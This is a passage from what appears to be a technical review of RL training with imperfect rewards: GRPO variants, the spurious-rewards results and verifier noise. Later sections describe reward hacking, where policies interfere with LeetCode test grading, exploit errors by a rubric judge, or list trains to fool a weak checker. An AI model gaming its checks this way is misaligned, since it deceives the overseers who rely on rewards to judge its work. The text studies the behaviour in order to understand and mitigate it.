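GDPO, proposed by Liu, Dong and colleagues, keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately, then adds the resulting advantages and rescales them over the whole batch. This preserves some distinctions that GRPO loses. With two pass/fail rewards and two answers, GRPO gives the better answer the same advantage whether it passes one more check than the other answer or two more. Under GDPO, the advantage is twice as large for two more checks as for one, before the final rescaling. Liu, Dong and colleagues also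 claim that GDPO can recover a signal when all the totals are tied, citing an example where three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. But the separate advantages in that example are opposites, so they still add up to zero.

Normalizing each reward separately is risky when one of them comes from an uninformative judge. For example, a fluency judge might score every answer between 0.98 and 1.00. GRPO adds those scores to the test results before normalizing, so the tests usually determine which answers rank higher. GDPO would first rescale the fluency scores to the same spread as the test results, giving both equal influence unless the developer lowers the judge's weight.

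### Three methods and one number

Bay and Yearick's paper of July 2026 compares GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO when every reward is 0 or 1. If a share p of a group's answers passes, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the three methods differ only in how they treat σ. GRPO weights the group's update by σ, and Dr. GRPO weights it by σ². DAPO keeps GRPO's weight but replaces the groups in which σ is zero.

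With 0/1 rewards, a nonzero σ can't be arbitrarily small. Even in a group of 16 with one success, σ is about half as large as in an evenly split group, so not dividing by σ only halves the lopsided group's relative weight. That effect is small enough to explain why the DARLING researchers saw little difference on maths problems. Continuous scores have no such minimum, so whether to divide by σ can matter far more.

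The filter in *RAGEN-2* also uses σ, ranking groups by σ² and dropping the lowest. The paper describes DAPO's replacement of zero-variance groups as the limiting case in which the filter keeps all of the variance. None of these methods can distinguish differences in quality from errors in the judge, because they use only the scores. A developer could check by having the judge score the same answers several times. If repeated scores for one answer vary as much as the scores of different answers, dividing by σ mostly magnifies noise. This test would miss a bias that gives an answer the same wrong score every time.

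### Adding noise on purpose

The 2025 paper *ReDit* (short for "reward dithering") adds random noise to discrete rewards before GRPO computes the advantages. It reports matching ordinary GRPO's performance in about a tenth of the training steps.

The noise mainly affects groups whose rewards would otherwise be equal and give no training signal. Suppose all eight answers to a problem fail, and the software adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each zero. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noise, so the advantages are of ordinary size however small the noise is. If the noise is normally distributed, the failed answer with the highest reward gets an advantage of about 1.6 on average, compared with about 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. In a group with one success and seven failures, the same noise only lowers the success's typical advantage from 2.65 to about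 2.62.

Noise can therefore move a policy, but not in any consistent direction. If a policy fails every attempt at a problem, random updates might happen to take it somewhere it occasionally succeeds, and from then on the judge's real verdicts can guide it. But each of the eight failed answers is equally likely to be favored by chance, so the random updates average out to zero, as they do with a coin-flip judge. *RAGEN-2* proves that under independent updates of this kind, the expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 100 steps, the policy has typically moved about ten times as far as after one.

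The same random updates also disturb the policy on problems it already solves reliably, where GRPO without the noise would leave it unchanged. The noise also prevents safeguards from detecting equal rewards. If DAPO checked the rewards after the noise was added, it would find no zero-variance groups to replace, and a developer who counted such groups to detect a collapsed judge would find none. Two runs, one with noise added only to unanimous groups and the other only to mixed groups, would show whether the reported speed-up comes from random exploration or from some effect on groups that already had a signal.

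## Rewards that carry no information about correctness

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced a judge's real scores with noise, whereas ReDit adds noise to them. One Qwen model trained this way improved at maths almost as much as it did with a correct answer key. A coin-flip reward has a J of 0, so in theory it should leave a policy about where it started, and researchers still disagree about why the model improved.

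### The experiment

Shao and colleagues trained several models with GRPO on the same maths problems and changed only the reward. The majority-vote reward gave 1 for matching the most common of 64 answers the model wrote before this training. The format reward gave 1 to any answer with something in the box meant for the final result. The incorrect reward used only problems on which the majority answer was wrong, and gave 1 for matching that answer. The random reward gave 1 half the time, whatever the answer.

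The table shows gains in percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 is a harder contest.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | – |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The results also depended on the model. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 training steps to gain anything from random rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards.

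Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random, rather than 50%, still eventually added 15 to 20 points. Rewarding none had no effect. At 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a reward, but the single rewarded answer in such a group gets a large advantage.

### Code reasoning and the clipping rule

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score from 49.4% to 59.5%, about half of the actual gain. Without this training, starting every answer with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised the model's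 score to 64.4%.

It is less obvious why random rewards should favour code. Even if most of the rewarded answers were correct, that would not explain it, because most of the penalized answers would be correct too, as Shao and colleagues point out, and the two effects would cancel.

One proposed explanation is that the bias comes from GRPO's clipping rule. The optimizer usually makes several updates with the same batch of answers, and it tracks the ratio between each token's new and old probability. Once the ratio exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token's probability up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8, a negative advantage no longer pushes it down, but a positive one still pushes it up. With random rewards, the pushes cancel inside this range, and outside it the only pushes left are back towards the range. A token that started at a probability of 0.01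 can leave the range on either side. A token that started at 0.9 can never rise above the range, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, so clipping can only favour it. On average, the rule therefore favours what the policy was already likely to write.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways, including making only one update per batch. Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably increased code reasoning or accuracy over 650 steps. But these runs were unstable, and some random seeds still produced high scores. The original paper left the mechanism unresolved. The abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation and adds that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

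Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They trained the same model on the same data and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unclipped part points in random directions while the correction pushes steadily in one. At a ratio of 17, the correction's accumulated effect would overtake that of the unclipped part after about 17², or 290, steps, and the main runs of Shao and colleagues lasted 300.

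The training runs are better evidence. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping made the policy's answers less varied, and they became more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in both cases. The two teams used different prompts, which may matter for this model. Both also saw large differences between runs, so a few runs with and without clipping can't settle the question.

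### Memorized problems and unfamiliar prompts

Another explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly.

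Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long arithmetic expressions that a program generated at random. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its accuracy. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the original result. Their evidence that contamination played a role is stronger than their evidence that ability did not. A model can be strong at competition problems and weak at long calculations, so the arithmetic test removed much of the model's advantage along with the leaked answers.

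Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. After training on spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text, including the problems. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both. The researchers also copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one. Copying activations from the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 20 recovered much of the accuracy, and scaling certain neurons there raised or lowered scores on the contaminated test.

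These experiments locate a change that affects the model's answers but don't fully establish that it is memory retrieval. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That group would also include problems the model solved by switching to code or presenting its answer better. On LiveMathBench, where they assume no leakage, accuracy rose slightly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

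Much of the gain may not require training at all. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and that training on random rewards roughly restored it to its level without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points on MATH-500 compared with Qwen's default prompt. The team's paper describes the same effect with lorem ipsum placeholder text. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt before anyone claims that its reasoning improved. By that standard, the 21.4-point gain is little evidence of better reasoning, though it still shows that random rewards moved the policy towards answers that scored better.

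### Stronger models and the OLMo checkpoints

Chen and colleagues offer a different account, in which stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. Damage here means the advantage, before division by σ, that correct answers should have received but did not. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, that is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that the correct answers would receive from a perfect judge, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, however strong the model is. The smaller damage to a strong model can explain why its training is steadier, but not why the model improves.

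Chen and colleagues' evidence that the effect extends beyond Qwen comes from a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the gradients exploded and the score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. They acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this experiment can't rule out memorization.

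Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by generating new maths questions. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the model's developers had begun training it on higher-quality and more task-focused text. Each row below covers 16 runs.

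| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the quality of the sampled answers can't be the whole explanation. But the rise to 80% came from a single run, and the other 15 runs in that row gained about 0.4 points on average. The last row is more convincing, because its average gain is still about 12 points without the best run.

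Another experiment replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and put the answer in a set format, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no maths questions, so the policy could not have learned to solve them, but it could have become more likely to reason and to format its answers as instructed.

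Mao and colleagues interpret these results as measuring reachability, the best performance that further training can bring out of a model under given limits. Their formal definition uses the expected result over repeated runs, but the headline figures are the best of 16 or 32 runs. They therefore show what random-reward training can achieve in a lucky run, not what it usually achieves.

### What the optimizer was optimizing

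Under a coin-flip reward, every policy has the same expected reward, so no update can increase it. The updates still make some of the policy's own answers more likely and others less likely, at random.

Without clipping, these updates have no preferred direction at first order, but clipping may bias them towards common habits. Either way, they act on behaviour the policy already has, and a maths benchmark measures only part of the result. A small change in habits can greatly help a model that is already able to solve many of the problems but often fails because of the prompt or its choice of method. The same change can have no benefit for a model without this unused ability, or make it worse.

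Contamination and code reasoning are therefore compatible explanations, since contamination concerns what the model had already learned and code reasoning concerns how it reached its answers. Clipping is a proposed reason for the direction of the change, but the runs are unstable enough that luck is a serious alternative. Researchers who report the best of many runs also add a selection step that random rewards lack, because they use correct answers to choose that run.

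### The theory behind the J = 0 boundary

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues explain mathematically why a coin-flip judge should leave accuracy unchanged on average. They treat training as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Each arm is a way of answering a prompt. In the simplest version there are only two, a correct one and an incorrect one, and the policy picks the incorrect one with probability p. For large groups, p changes at the rate

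dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, and J/σ is the average gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers. One factor of p(1 − p) arises because training compares correct answers with incorrect ones, which requires both. The other comes from the softmax function, which makes probabilities near 0 or 1 hard to change.

Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy gives both correct and wrong answers, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. Wrong answers gradually disappear if J is positive and replace correct ones if it is negative. If J is zero, p changes only by random drift. If the policy never gives a correct answer, p is 1 and stays there whatever the judge does.

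The title refers to the idea that, as long as J is positive, errors by the judge should change the rate of learning but not the outcome. The change in rate can be large. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the judge accepts every correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it rejects even a small fixed share of correct ones. This fits the problem with maths verifiers late in training, when false rejections make up a growing share of the failures.

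The theory also explains why two judges in the Python experiment produced different gains despite having the same J of 0.3. The advantage gaps below are averages over all possible combinations of verdicts, for groups of eight and a policy that solves 12.8% of problems.

| J | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Average advantage gap | Change in problems solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
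| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 2.26 | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 1.38 | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 0.75 | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 0.60 | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | −0.19 | −12.6 |

In the first five rows, the gains follow the gaps closely, even though the calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard. In the last row, only the direction matches. The push there is less than a third as strong as the lenient judge's in the fourth row, yet the policy lost nearly all of its ability, perhaps because truncated answers earned nothing.

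The runs were too short to test whether noisy judges eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones. They also had no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi note that, according to the same theory, a policy trained with this penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training would not necessarily close the gap.

The coin-flip judge added 0.6 points here and 21.4 points in Shao and colleagues' experiments. This version of the bandit model omits clipping and divides answers only into correct and incorrect, so it can't represent a habit such as writing code, which may spread for reasons unrelated to the judge and raise accuracy.

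### Errors the policy can learn to use

The J = 0 boundary holds for random errors, where the judge's chance of misjudging an answer depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared these with systematic errors, which depend on what the answer looks like. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, using an exact checker that they altered in various ways.

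Random errors delayed learning but mostly led to a similar final accuracy. A checker that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical notation had the same effect. The policy first stopped using the notation, then learned the arithmetic normally. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a policy trained with a checker that rejected English learned to answer in Chinese.

Wrongly accepted answers had worse effects. One checker accepted any result close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all wrong answers, because the policy had learned to get close. Almost every rollout then earned full marks, so the reward no longer separated right answers from wrong ones and learning stalled, even though the checker's rule had not changed.

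Two checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word, "Certainly" for one and "python" for the other. Under the "Certainly" checker, the policy began its answers with that word and otherwise reasoned much as before, so accuracy levelled off below that of the clean run. Under the "python" checker, it began to write code it could not run and make up the output, which explains the collapse in accuracy mentioned earlier.

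Shao and colleagues had also tried rewarding answers for containing "python", and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by at least as much as when its answers were forced to begin with Python. That model was more accurate when it used code, but using code was disastrous for the models of Egashira and colleagues. A reward for a feature unrelated to correctness can raise or lower accuracy, depending on what else the policy does when it produces that feature.

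Gupta and Joshi report that the damage in these experiments followed the product of how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how large an advantage answers with the trigger received.

### Rewarding only the format

A format reward ignores the content of an answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) uses it to represent a collapsed verifier. It can still be informative at first if the final test also requires the format. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are boxed and 40 of those are correct, while the test counts the 20 unboxed answers as wrong. The format reward accepts all 40 correct answers and 40 of the 60 incorrect ones, so J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.33. Once every answer is boxed, the policy has recovered the score it lost to missing boxes, but the reward accepts everything and J is 0.

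The format reward is therefore a useful baseline for the other rewards. Zhu and Kang re-examined the wrong labels that Shao and colleagues used and found that at least 16% were actually correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model did no better than when trained with the format reward, and on MATH-500 it scored 9 points below a model trained on correct labels.

A judge that rewards only wrong answers has a negative J, so the bandit model predicts a collapse, but none occurred here. The choice of problems may explain why. The labels were the policy's own most common answers to problems it usually got wrong, so it had few correct answers to unlearn, and the habit of giving a clear final answer could carry over to other problems.

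Labels that were random whole numbers did far more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Unlike a coin-flip reward, which treats all answers alike, these labels can never reward a fraction or a formula. That gives the policy something systematic to learn, although Zhu and Kang don't show that this caused the decline.

A format reward can also sharply reduce accuracy. In a small open experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school maths problems and rewarded it only for putting its answer in the requested tags. The share of answers in the correct format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The accuracy measure used the last number in the text, with or without tags, so learning the format could not directly raise measured accuracy.

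Most of the damage came by step 20, when format had reached 0.967 and accuracy had dropped to 0.060. After that, few groups could have contained both passes and failures. The 512-token limit may have contributed, because an answer cut off before the closing tag earned nothing, which favours short answers over careful ones. When the researcher gave correctness 70% of the reward and format 30%, both improved, with accuracy rising from 0.258 to 0.325. Each setup had only one run, but the fall to 0.025 is too large to attribute to ordinary variation in the score.

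### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

The title of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) seems to contradict this. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and reversed every unit test result for a random share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within 1 point of the clean run, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

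Reversing a whole group replaces each advantage with its negative. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is

(1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A

At a 20% flip rate, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still favors correct answers. At 50% it disappears, which is the same J = 0 boundary as before. These runs kept a fixed penalty for missing code blocks, however, so the policy could still learn format.

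Reversing individual results did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best scores of two models by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while reversing whole groups lowered them by 0.5 to 1.4 points. J is 0.8 in both cases. One explanation is that the two methods affect unanimous groups differently. If all eight programs are correct, reversing the whole group makes them all fail, and the advantages remain zero. Reversing each result separately at a 10% rate produces at least one false failure in 57% of such groups, which pushes the policy away from a correct answer. Most of these comparisons had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

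Gupta and Joshi explain the apparent conflict between the two titles by the kind of error each paper studied. Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that matched mistakes the policy already tended to make. The amount of error also matters. When Zhu and Kang replaced 10% of the labels, their model lost 1.5 points, not far from the losses that Plesner and colleagues call tolerable. Zhu and Kang's striking losses came from replacing all the labels.

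Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704. The smaller judge was less accurate and may also have made more errors that the policy could learn to exploit. The experiment can't separate these two possible causes of the lower score.

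Models also differ in how much random reward error they tolerate. Lv and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the bandit model predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so most of the evidence for tolerance comes from the model family that also improved when trained on coin-flip rewards.

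## Tasks where only a shortcut earns reward

A policy has the most to gain from a judge's systematic errors on problems the policy can't solve, because exploiting those errors is the only way to earn a higher reward. Suppose a policy writes 16 programs for a hard problem, of which 15 are honest attempts that fail and one passes by exploiting a flaw in the test software. As the only success, the cheating program gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, and each honest attempt gets about −0.26.

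The shortcut gains less where honest attempts also succeed. If k of G rollouts pass, honestly or not, each of them gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k):

| Honest attempts that pass, out of 15 | Advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0 |

### A loophole in a coding environment

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. A flaw in the test software let a program interfere with its own grading, so a wrong program could earn as much as a correct one. Nobody told the model about the flaw. The results below come from runs in which nothing detected or penalized cheating.

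In a first version of the experiment, from December 2025, training lasted 200 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. Before training, the model tried to interfere with the tests in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four or five steps' worth of rollouts. The model found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it interfered with the tests in about 93% of its answers to new problems. About 79% of all answers were wrong programs that passed this way. Another 14% were correct programs that interfered with the tests even though doing so could not increase their reward.

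The untrained model had solved about 12% of the new problems, so training with the loophole did not eliminate its ability to solve them, but the model showed little sign of improvement. In some runs, correct answers became rarer towards the end as incorrect programs that used the loophole replaced them.

The model had been getting better at solving problems honestly before that. In the later version, which had ten runs of 400 steps, it solved about 20% of the training problems at the start and about 35% when cheating broke out. An honest program therefore earned about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average, while a successful shortcut earned 3.5.

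Within a group, a correct program and a successful shortcut get the same advantage. The shortcut probably spread faster because it works on every problem, whereas a correct algorithm usually solves only one. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, learning to finish an answer carried over between prompts, because every prompt requires it and the gradients add up across the batch. The researchers detected no carry-over for knowledge specific to one problem.

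The tests were uninformative on problems where every honest attempt failed, and they wrongly accepted the few programs that cheated. Before training, they accepted at most 0.1% of wrong programs, so their J was about 0.999 if they accepted every correct one. Training changed the programs but not the tests. Afterwards, at least 79 of every 86 wrong programs passed, so J was at most 0.08.

### How a rare behaviour takes off

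A rare behaviour spreads only if training rewards it often enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often is enough, using small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. A familiar tool usually works in these puzzles, but sometimes the model has to switch to another after repeated failures. Switching is the right behaviour in those cases, but GRPO reinforces a rare success in the same way whether the model achieves it honestly or through a shortcut.

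The untrained model's behaviour can be used to estimate how many groups in a run should contain at least one successful switch. When the expected number was about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. At about 35, half did, and at about 80, nine in ten did. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of using the tool there rose by 93 percentage points. When switching was too rare to be learned, training made it rarer still, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards.

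We can try the same calculation on the LeetCode experiment. With an attempt rate of 0.09%, about 1.4% of groups of 16 contain an attempt to cheat. That makes about 46 such groups in 200 steps and 92 in 400, or fewer if we count only successful attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues would expect most runs to take off in this range, and all ten of the 400-step runs did. The match may be a coincidence, because the threshold depends on the learning rate and model size, and their largest model had only 85 million parameters.

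The starting rate also doesn't determine when a shortcut takes over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs on LeetCode problems with this loophole or a similar one. Some policies that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The second loophole let a program pass by satisfying only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, ordinary faulty programs passed this way fairly often, and programs that simply returned the expected outputs were much rarer. Yet programs that returned the expected outputs came to dominate, perhaps because that method works on any problem with visible examples.

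The two studies found different effects of group size. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of attempts the same and found that 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. A large group often contains several successes, and the extra ones add little. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt could make cheating start earlier. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain the difference. With the division, a lone success gets an advantage of 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64. Without it, as in the puzzle experiments, the larger group barely increases the advantage, from 0.94 to 0.98. Larger groups could also have meant more attempts per step in the LeetCode runs.

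Once a shortcut is common, it can reinforce itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a simplified form of training without sampling noise, in which the judge accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p rises from 40% to 90% while q rises from 5% to 80%, the reward more than doubles, but correct answers fall from 38% to 18% of all answers. Wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to q, so a larger q shifts training more strongly towards them, other things being equal.

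Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record. The rewards (and therefore their variance), answers and gradients would be exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct.

### Do shortcuts appear more often on hard problems?

Wong and colleagues compared training sets of equal size but different difficulty, and counted a run as cheating once shortcuts outnumbered correct answers. All ten runs on the hardest set, where the untrained model solved 20% of problems, ended up cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, where it solved 49%. Cheating also came about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Extending those runs to 800 steps made little difference, so easier problems seem to prevent cheating in some runs rather than just delay it. Part of the gap could come from the definition of cheating, because correct answers are rarer on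 hard problems.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) separated the effect of difficulty from that of the supply of honest rewards. It trained two other small models on LeetCode problems with a similar flaw. Both models tried to cheat from the first steps but did it badly, switched to honest solving, and returned to cheating with a better method after about 25 steps. When easy and medium problems replaced the medium and hard ones, one model kept solving honestly, but the other still returned to cheating. The researchers then limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. This is the best evidence that a shortage of rewards for honest work causes the return to cheating, because the limit didn't change the problems.

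Tests of finished models mostly show more cheating on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) made three games harder in five stages, and cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), none of 13 models cheated less on the harder versions of the tasks, though some increases were tiny, such as from 0% to 1.8%.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model must find the rule that separates two groups of trains. Some models listed the trains in one group instead of giving a rule, and a weak checker accepted this. Across all models, there were 40 such shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The researchers also trained two copies of one model. The copy trained with the weak checker learned the shortcut. The other copy did not, because its checker also renamed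 the trains, which makes a list useless but leaves a real rule valid.

Other results complicate this picture. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the tasks on which the most models attempted to cheat tended to have the widest spread of rewards, and were at the edge of what the models could solve rather than beyond it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less successful cheating on LeetCode problems than on an easier benchmark, and attributes this to the shortcut also being harder to carry out. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to react to an irrelevant cue on a task where its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75%, but not on a maths task where its accuracy stayed flat.

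The last result suggests there are two kinds of shortcut. The LeetCode loophole replaces solving the problem, so it increases reward only where an honest attempt would have failed. An irrelevant cue earns nothing by itself and can spread only alongside successful behaviour. The first kind should therefore spread more easily on hard problems, and the second on problems the policy is learning to solve. A direct test for the first kind would sort the problems in a training run by whether the policy could solve them beforehand, then compare where shortcuts first appeared.

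### Weak and strong judges of rubrics

A language-model judge that applies a rubric has many small flaws, rather than the single flaw that decided the outcome of the coding experiment. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in one set of runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in the other. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but did not supply rewards.

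Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, wrongly accepted 10.3%, and wrongly rejected 6.8%. On science criteria, it agreed on 75.8%, wrongly accepted 19.8%, and wrongly rejected 4.4%. If answers met about 30% of the criteria, its J would have been about 0.6 in both subjects, making it far from uninformative.

During training, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to accept and measured how many of them the whole panel rejected:

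| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rejected share may overstate how much the policy learned to exploit the judge. Once real improvement slows, fewer of the newly accepted criteria are genuine, so the rejected share can grow even if the judge makes only its usual random errors. But random errors would not explain why GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's stopped.

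HealthBench scores differed in the same way. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. Each setup had only one run, but medical runs with larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed a similar rise in wrongly accepted criteria.

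GPT-5.4 helped to sort 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria into three types of mistake:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts.
- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated, such as a claim it only implied or a missing reason.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

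The policy produced more of all three during training, but these proportions hardly changed, so it did not concentrate on one weakness. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

GPT-4o-mini was therefore wrong on particular criteria but informative on average. The answers could improve at first because its correct verdicts also trained the policy. Later, more of the remaining ways to raise the score depended on GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

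### What a stronger judge did not fix

Even a more accurate judge can enforce only what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

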